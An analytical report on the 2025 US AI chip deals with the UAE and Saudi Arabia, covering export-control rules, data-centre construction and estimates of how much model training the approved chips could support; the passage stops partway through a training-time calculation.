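# Whether the 2025 US chip deals give the UAE and Saudi Arabia frontier-scale compute

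## What was agreed in May 2025, and what counts as frontier-scale compute

In May 2025, President Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During the tour, the US government and American companies announced plans to supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE with large numbers of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, and to build data centres of up to five gigawatts to house them. The plans departed from earlier US policy. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) report in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later, it extended the restrictions to countries including the UAE because it feared that Chinese firms would obtain the chips through intermediaries.

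People disagree about whether the deals give the two countries enough compute (processing capacity for training and running AI models) to develop a frontier model, meaning one about as capable as the best at the time. They disagree partly because they count different things. Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), judged that if all the proposals came together, the Gulf would become "a third power centre in global AI competition", after the United States and China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the Emirati project as something closer to an American outpost, with American companies operating the data centres and selling cloud services from them. Both could be right, because a gigawatt of data centres in the Gulf adds to the region's share of the world's compute whoever rents it. But training a Gulf model takes capacity that a Gulf developer can use, and much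 less of that was promised in May.

### The UAE agreements

The US and UAE governments signed an AI agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May and named their framework the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In the four-paragraph official summary, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States commits to facilitating a one-gigawatt AI data centre, the start of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, subject to US security standards. The governments also agreed to set up, within 30 days, a working group to monitor progress.

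The cluster is the UAE–US AI Campus, a ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. G42 builds it and American companies operate it. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The campus's stated purpose is to give US cloud companies a regional base from which they can offer fast services to nearly half the world's population. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the compute is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft and Amazon. G42 could qualify as an approved provider through its own cloud company, Core42, but the wording does not guarantee it any share.

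A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced plans for the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE after OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the UAE president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, part of the Blackwell Ultra generation, and the first 200 megawatts would start up in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave the same size and date.

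The plan beyond those 200 megawatts was loose. According to ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, G42 would pay for the buildings, but the partners had not finalised the rest of the project. ComSoc also reported that Cisco's commitment was a memorandum of understanding with the other partners, which is normally a statement of intent, not an order. The partners also talked more about running models than training them. They promised "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers from finished models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the platform would let every UAE government agency connect its data to the world's most advanced AI models, which doesn't require anyone in the UAE to train a model.

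In return, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This was in addition to an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Reuters had described a stricter draft in which G42 would have to build a similar American facility for each one it built at home. The published wording is easier to meet because financing counts, but the sums are still large. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. At that price, five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion, and the UAE would have to support American capacity on the same scale.

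The UAE's promises about China are less clear. In the published commitments, the UAE agrees to align its national security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of US technology and check who uses the compute. The UAE's ambassador in Washington added regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). None of these texts contains a promise to break with China, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for chips. G42 had begun removing Chinese hardware and selling Chinese investments before May 2025, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, though Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the country. Most likely, the UAE gave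 up Chinese technology in the facilities that hold American chips and kept the rest of its trade with China.

The best-known figure for the UAE's chip imports is 500,000 a year, but no official text confirms it. Hawkins and colleagues, reporting for Bloomberg on 13 May from unnamed sources, wrote that the UAE might import that many of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the other four-fifths to US companies building data centres in the country. Reuters gave the same figures two days later, from two anonymous sources. The sources added that the arrangement might last until 2030, that negotiators could still change it and that opposition within the US government had grown over the previous day. After the signing, Reuters pointed out that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned greater access to chips. Al Otaiba's statement contains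 no figure either. The 500,000 is therefore best treated as a ceiling from a negotiating draft.

### The Saudi deals

Saudi Arabia got large company announcements but no agreement between governments comparable to the UAE's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) records the kingdom's pledges to invest in the United States. On the American side, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no public US–Saudi framework like the Emirati one as late as October 2025.

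The buyer in nearly every case is HUMAIN, an AI company launched that same month by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. On 13 May HUMAIN and Nvidia announced data centres with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The first phase would be a single supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. NVIDIA (2025) gave no price or delivery date, but it described the purpose as "training and deploying sovereign AI models at scale", which is much closer to a frontier ambition than anything in the Emirati announcements.

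HUMAIN signed a second agreement the same day, with AMD. The two companies would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 megawatts over five years (AMD, 2025). The sites would stretch "from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States", so some of that capacity would be outside Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* reported that the first 50 megawatts were due by the end of 2025. That date now looks optimistic, because in November 2025 AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN were still only announcing plans to form a joint venture (AMD, 2025).

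Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, and HUMAIN also announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion in what they called an AI Zone. AWS would run the cloud there, and HUMAIN would build its own models on it. HUMAIN aimed well beyond these deals, for 6.6 gigawatts and 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, Chavez reports. The Nvidia and AMD deals together come to one gigawatt at most.

The US–UAE agreement was signed, but its published summary commits the United States to facilitating a project, not to any quantity of chips. Nvidia and AMD both labelled their Saudi plans as forward-looking statements, the legal term for expectations that may not come true, and AMD listed export licensing among the risks. The 18,000 GB300s were the most definite item in either country because the quantity, product and buyer were all named, but they also needed a US export licence, and nobody had announced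 one.

### Units of compute

The announcements describe the deals in dollars, chips and megawatts, none of which directly measures what a developer can train. Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number it performs per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, with a Blackwell chip counting as roughly 2.5.

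AMD and HUMAIN expected "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026. One exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the peak of about a thousand H100s, so the phrase could describe a fairly small installation. Bloomberg's sources put G42's purchases over the life of the UAE deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 100,000 Blackwell chips a year, G42 would get only 750,000 H100-equivalents in three years, so Bloomberg's range implies either faster chips in the later years or a deal that runs to 2030.

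Megawatts measure the electric power a data centre can draw, and can be used to estimate its chip count when none has been published. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) uses about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 500 per megawatt. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, reached the same rate in The National (2025), estimating that five gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The rate varies in real projects. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes a later HUMAIN plan for about 27,000 chips in up to 84 megawatts, or some 320 per megawatt. Cooling and networking take part of the power, and newer chips tend to draw more each.

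Chavez gives a much lower figure, about 100,000 GB300s for Stargate UAE's whole gigawatt. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures and probably covers only the first 200 megawatts, which would hold 100,000 chips at the usual rate of 500 per megawatt. At that rate, the reported 500,000 chips a year would fill about a gigawatt. G42's fifth would fill 200 megawatts, and HUMAIN's first 18,000 chips would need only about 36.

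To get from chips to models, one needs an estimate of what a training run costs. The standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and then only the active ones count.)

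Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Chips in real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of their peak speed, so one H100 would finish in about three and a half days. A thousand H100s would, in principle, take five minutes.

### Two tests of frontier scale

"Frontier-scale" is a phrase that OpenAI applied to its own Stargate programme without defining it. It can mean two quite different amounts of compute.

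The smaller amount is enough to train one model the size of the best current models within a few months, counting only the final run that produces the finished model. Whether a cluster can do this depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the time available. The chips also have to work as one machine, so 100,000 of them in a single cluster are more useful than the same number spread across ten sites. The amount required also rises over time, so a cluster that would have been large enough in May 2025 may be too small by the time it is switched on.

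The larger amount is enough for a leading developer's whole operation. Before the final run, researchers test designs in many experiments, most of which lead nowhere. After the final run, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. The formula above leaves out the compute needed to generate those attempts. Serving users then takes roughly two operations per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes, for as long as people use it. A developer with only enough compute for the final run would have to get its design right without testing it, or take the design from someone else. So a country could pass the training-run test and still have no company able to keep up with OpenAI or Google.

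Neither test covers who decides how the chips are used, and the two countries' deals differ on this. In Stargate UAE, G42 owns the buildings while American companies run the systems inside. HUMAIN is to own and operate its Nvidia data centres itself. Of the four Gulf partnerships Chavez compares, he judges that this one gives the host country the most autonomy. HUMAIN could therefore use all of its first 18,000 chips for a homegrown Saudi model, within the conditions of any export licence. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are several times larger, but an Emirati developer could use only the capacity that the operators made available.

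## What US export rules allow each country to receive

### Why the May announcements moved no chips

Exporters needed permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The company and government announcements of May 2025 did not change this. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4. Since November 2023, BIS has required an export licence for advanced chips going to any country in these three groups, except a few that also belong to a group of close partners.

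On 13 May, the day HUMAIN signed with Nvidia and AMD, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It extended the licence requirement to the whole world and would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could import. BIS's decision removed the prospect of a cap but left the older licence requirement in force. BIS later explained in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, that since May 2025 it had enforced the worldwide requirement only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

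The last part of that requirement also applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that they need licences. A Chinese cloud company therefore could not avoid the controls by taking delivery in Dubai or Riyadh.

### The licences of late 2025

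Microsoft received export licences before the Gulf buyers did. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that licences from the Biden administration had let the company build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which Microsoft would ship as GB300s. The September licences cover about 7,600 Blackwell chips. The A100 is about a third as fast as the H100, so the two amounts total roughly 26,000 H100-equivalents.

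The first authorisations for G42 and HUMAIN came on 19 November 2025, six months after the announcements. The Commerce Department approved both companies to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). On its own, this wording could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, and Bloomberg (2025), in *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* the next morning, both interpreted it as 35,000 each. That is the natural reading, and it gives a total of 70,000.

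The unit is less certain. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that joins one general-purpose processor to two Blackwell Ultra AI processors, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 70,000 AI processors. But the lower count is more likely, because Commerce wrote "chips" and Bloomberg described the allotment as equal to 35,000 processors. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, each company may buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents under the lower count, or twice that under the higher one. The words "the equivalent of" suggest that the limit applies to computing power, in which case a company could fill part of it with other chips, such as AMD's.

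Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them, so outsiders can't check whether they restrict who may rent the chips or what models a tenant may train on them. Commerce also said that BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still open.

Both authorisations were small compared with the buyers' plans. Bloomberg's sources had expected G42 to get about 100,000 chips a year. Hancock reports that on the day of the approval, HUMAIN announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times what Commerce then allowed. The Middle East Institute nevertheless saw the approvals as a regulatory precedent. Commerce had previously licensed shipments to Microsoft, an American company, and was now licensing large shipments to companies backed by the Gulf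 states.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for the UAE's most important buyers with an exemption. It first moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. That change alone would have ended the licence requirement for advanced chips across the whole country, so BIS wrote a separate requirement for the UAE into the regulations. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that other countries outside groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 can generally receive the chips without a licence.

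BIS then exempted shipments if the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | End date of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
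| MGX, a state-backed AI investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

Companies not on the list can apply to join it. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that BIS will consider an applicant's compliance record but has not specified what an application should contain.

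The rule doesn't limit how many chips an approved buyer can import. It also doesn't impose security or reporting conditions specific to these chips, like those Commerce announced in November 2025, although the two governments may have agreed on some privately. The older restrictions on dangerous end uses and blacklisted end users still apply.

G42 and Core42 also got less than the American companies because their exemption covers only advanced computing items, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The American companies can also use a broader exception for other controlled goods, including thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

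### How the rule works for three buyers

OpenAI can bring as many chips as it likes into Abu Dhabi for its own use, with no end date. At Stargate UAE, where G42 owns the buildings, either company can take delivery while both are approved. If G42's exemption lapses, a shipment to G42 for OpenAI's use would need a licence, but one that OpenAI or Oracle received for its own use would not. The American partners could therefore keep Stargate UAE supplied after April 2027 by taking delivery of the chips themselves, though Emirati companies would then hold less of the hardware.

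G42 has the same freedom until 6 April 2027, four months from now. In the introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply for approval like anyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS eases US Export Controls for UAE* gives the deadline as 270 days from the rule's filing. BIS did not define a US company. The term might mean a company headquartered in the United States, which is how the rule describes the eight American firms, or one under American ownership. Under a note to the list, both exemptions end automatically on that date unless BIS issues a notice, even if G42 has become a US company.

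In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale would be easy to arrange but might not satisfy BIS. A majority sale or a move of headquarters probably would, but it would also weaken Abu Dhabi's control of the company it chose to lead its AI programme. Most likely, G42 will sell a stake and BIS will extend the exemption, since both governments want the campus to go ahead. If BIS lets the exemption lapse, G42 would keep the chips it already has, because the rule doesn't require it to return them, but new shipments would need a licence or a fresh approval.

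The third buyer is a state research institute, such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which developed the Falcon models. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, so it is arguably a government agency. But BIS exempted "government agencies of the UAE" without defining the term, and it expressly excluded state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. An institute with its own legal identity and a government budget could be exempt or excluded. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers agencies of a single emirate as well as federal ones. A careful exporter would treat the institute as unapproved until BIS confirmed otherwise.

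The institute could still use American chips by renting them. US export regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. A cloud customer receives no goods, so the institute could probably train a model on Core42's or Microsoft's machines without being on the list. The rule would then allow an Emirati developer to build a large model, but the developer would depend on the capacity an approved company agreed to rent out.

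### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

BIS made no comparable change for Saudi Arabia in 2026. The kingdom gained an AI partnership agreement with the United States in November 2025, which it had lacked in May, but it has no list of approved entities. HUMAIN, Saudi government agencies and American companies operating there all need licences for large shipments of advanced chips.

In the most recent change to the rules, on 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS also extended the requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips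 will be diverted, but American companies in those five countries can receive chips without a licence if the exporter files reports. American companies in Saudi Arabia got no such exemption, so on paper Microsoft can now supply a data centre in Malaysia more easily than one in Riyadh.

This matters most for HUMAIN's larger projects. The company's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 Nvidia chips would fit within the November 2025 authorisation if HUMAIN has not used much of it elsewhere. Adding the 18,000 chips of its first supercomputer would bring the total to about 45,000 and exceed the limit, unless the two plans overlap. In November 2025, Elon Musk and HUMAIN also announced a 500-megawatt data centre for Musk's company xAI. At 500 chips per megawatt, it would need about 250,000 chips, seven times HUMAIN's authorisation. xAI is an approved entity in the UAE, but that approval does not cover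 Saudi Arabia.

Commerce has promised to keep supporting exports to both countries and may well grant more licences. But HUMAIN has to apply for each one, and the US government can slow Saudi Arabia's programme by leaving an application unanswered.

### The dispute over easing the controls

BIS justified the July rule mainly by the US alliance with the UAE. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US–Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. American companies, particularly in technology, also stand to make money from the rule, as *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports.

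Critics think the United States got too little from the bargain. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, called it unclear what Washington received in return. One answer, in BIS's press release, is that the UAE "reaffirmed" its May 2025 promise of matching investment in American data centres. But the UAE's ambassador had already cited such investment when Commerce approved the first chips (Al Otaiba 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). The critics are right that little on the economic side is new. The military support is new, and how many chips it is worth is a political judgement.

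Supporters also argue that if the United States won't sell to the Gulf, China will. Commerce said the November 2025 approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The argument was weak when the policy began. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. The argument gets stronger as Chinese production grows, and it was always stronger for cloud services and networking equipment, which Chinese companies were already selling in the region.

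The most serious objection is that Chinese companies could end up with the chips or the use of them. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until its upheaval in November 2026, admitted chip smuggling to China in testimony that Congress later released, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026). The US government also planned to blacklist a Singapore chip company over its links to an espionage investigation, according to a Reuters source cited in Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026). Neither case involved G42 or HUMAIN, but they show that a friendly government and a reputable supplier are not enough to keep track of chips.

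BIS replies that it has an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejected "inaccurate" commentary and expected the new status to improve security. Core42 gains directly from the rule, so one would expect him to take that view. Still, physical theft is probably the smaller risk at the big Gulf sites, because tens of thousands of chips in a few large buildings, with American companies running many of them, are easier to count than small shipments passing through resellers.

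Renting is harder to police because the chips never move. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country that it was not allowed to buy. BIS now requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives companies with headquarters in China, or in another D:5 country or Macau, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 16,000:

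12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is about 300 Blackwell chips, under 1 percent of G42's 2025 authorisation. The UAE's approved entities must also comply, because BIS put the new control in the part of the regulations that their exemption does not override. The control closes much of the gap if data-centre operators find out who really owns their customers.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the single sentence about MGX. The company had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a business affiliated with President Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Warren called on Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security. In the rule's defence, MGX is not an approved entity, so BIS can still refuse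 each application or attach conditions. MGX is also a large investor in AI, which gives it an ordinary reason to want servers. These facts don't establish whether the family's business influenced the decision. But Warren's demand for an explanation is fair, because BIS gave no reason for naming MGX and no other company in the rule gets the same promise.

Congress may tighten the rules. Hancock reported on 18 November 2026 that lawmakers were pushing to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence policy act. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had urged Congress to pass them, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also wanted chip controls in the defence act. The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf most directly, because it would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress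 review chip sales to China and other adversaries, and the MATCH Act is meant to get allies to adopt US controls on chipmaking equipment.

The executive branch can also become more cautious without a new law. According to Hancock, Gulf governments worry that the turmoil at Nvidia will make Washington slower to approve exports. Sam Winter-Levy, a critic of the July rule, told her he expected Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts but focus more on end-use checks and announce fewer new deals. Delays would hurt Saudi Arabia sooner than the UAE, because HUMAIN needs new licences to grow. The key decision for the UAE is whether BIS extends G42's exemption in April.

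## How much has been built, and what it could train

An export licence lets a company buy chips, but they can't train models until they are installed in a finished data centre with enough power and cooling. By December 2026, both countries had far more capacity planned than in operation. The UAE is building much larger data centres, while Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has a smaller amount of capacity already serving customers.

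### The UAE campus

The most detailed public record of Stargate UAE's progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), updated on 23 November, lists no capacity as running. Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings, which would provide the 200 megawatts promised for 2026, will start up around 1 December.

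Epoch's latest image of the site is from 16 November 2025, so neither the zero nor the projection reflects recent construction. At that point, both buildings were partly built and no others had clearly been started. Epoch estimated when they would be ready by comparing them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind but were going up faster, so Epoch expected both sites to be ready in December 2026. The Ajman project had already been delayed by more than a year, and the Iran war broke out three months after the image was taken.

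On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "expected to operate in 2026". They were therefore probably not fully running in early December, and a delay into 2027 would not be surprising.

| UAE–US AI Campus | Capacity | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW, of which Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW | May 2025 |
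| Financed | G42 pays for the buildings; no reliable figure in megawatts | May 2025 |
| Under construction | 200 MW | November 2025 (satellite image) |
| Running | None confirmed | November 2026 |

The table leaves out the rest of the country, where Microsoft had been running AI chips under earlier licences.

Epoch expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion, compared with the $30 billion Reuters reported. The date depends on when eight more 100-megawatt buildings are finished. In Epoch's optimistic case, construction of all eight would start in December 2025 and the full gigawatt would be ready by the third quarter of 2027.

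### What the war changed

After the US and Israeli strikes of February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces warned in a video that Stargate UAE was a potential target and showed a map of its claimed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked.

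Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first strikes. By September, four of Reuters' six sources expected the single ten-square-mile campus to become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground, and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The sources also described drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

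G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". This is compatible with Reuters' account, since two of its sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with extra protection against air attack. In the Saudi business press, Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) also reports that state-backed companies kept building through the war, after taking steps to protect their workers. So the war seems to have changed the plans for the other four gigawatts much more than those for Stargate UAE.

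Spreading the campus out would matter more for training than for serving users. Separate data centres can answer different users' questions with little communication between them, but the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, which gets slower and more expensive over long distances. Five gigawatts spread across several sites could therefore serve about as many people as five gigawatts on a single campus, but would be harder to use for one very large training run. Stargate's gigawatt would be large enough for most purposes if it stays on one site.

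### Electricity

At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. On that estimate, Stargate's gigawatt would use about 5 percent of current demand, and the first 200 megawatts about 1 percent. Electricity is therefore unlikely to delay the first phase, but the full campus would need a large expansion of supply.

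Demand on the grid also depends on whether the announced five gigawatts covers only the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power capacity the hardware needs. If the figure excludes them, the campus could need 6 to 7.5 gigawatts at its peak. Average use would be lower, because data centres typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. A dispersed design would also need a strong grid connection at every site.

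### Saudi Arabia

HUMAIN's targets are on the same scale as the UAE's, but their dates vary. In 2025 the goal was 6.6 gigawatts by 2030. In September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah reported that HUMAIN still planned more than six gigawatts and considered itself on schedule despite the war. Two months later, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) put the 2030 goal at three gigawatts. Either HUMAIN has halved its 2030 target, or it always meant the larger figure for a later date.

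Much less than that is in use. On 31 August 2026, AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN announced that systems in Saudi Arabia built on AMD's MI355X processors were serving customers there and abroad (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). AMD's first 50 megawatts were due by the end of 2025. Even if all 50 were now running, they would power only about 25,000 processors at 2 kilowatts each.

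HUMAIN's next step is a programme with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, for up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 processors. That number of processors is under 5 percent of the 600,000 Nvidia chips HUMAIN said in 2025 that it would buy. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. The other 34 megawatts would hold about 11,000 processors.

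| HUMAIN | Capacity | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 3 GW by 2030; over 6 GW in total | November and September 2026 |
| Financed | $667 million in loans, under a framework for 250 MW | November 2026 |
| Under construction | Unclear; the 84 MW Nvidia programme was still a plan | October 2026 |
| Running | AMD systems, probably 50 MW or less | August 2026 |

The loans come from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund and will pay for chips, substations and grid connections. They are the first under a framework, announced in January, that could provide up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts. Epoch's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE, $7.6 billion for 200 megawatts with chips included, gives an idea of how far the money goes:

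$7.6 billion ÷ 200 MW = $38 million per megawatt

At that price, $667 million would buy about 18 megawatts of equipped capacity. The 250 megawatts would cost $9.5 billion, eight times the maximum available under the framework, and three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion.

HUMAIN has other sources of money. The state oil company, Saudi Aramco, took a 49 percent stake in a deal that provides SR9.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) for future investment. HUMAIN also wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. If none of these sums overlap, they would bring the total, including the loans, to about $5.8 billion, enough for roughly 150 megawatts. The company can borrow more against its assets and its customers' contracts, and its owners are rich. But it has so far secured only a small part of what its 2030 target would cost.

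### How long a training run would take

The November 2025 authorisations let G42 and HUMAIN buy about 35,000 Blackwell chips each. What one such allotment could train depends on the speed of each chip. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 360 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit format for a GB300 rack of 72 processors, or 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> each, but that is the speed with "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that have been set to zero. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity. Without it, a processor in the previous model runs at half that speed, or 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, according to the specification page *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. The GB300 has the same 16-bit speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

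At 40 percent utilisation, the share of peak speed assumed earlier:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

The total of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is a reasonable size for a current frontier model, for reasons given below.

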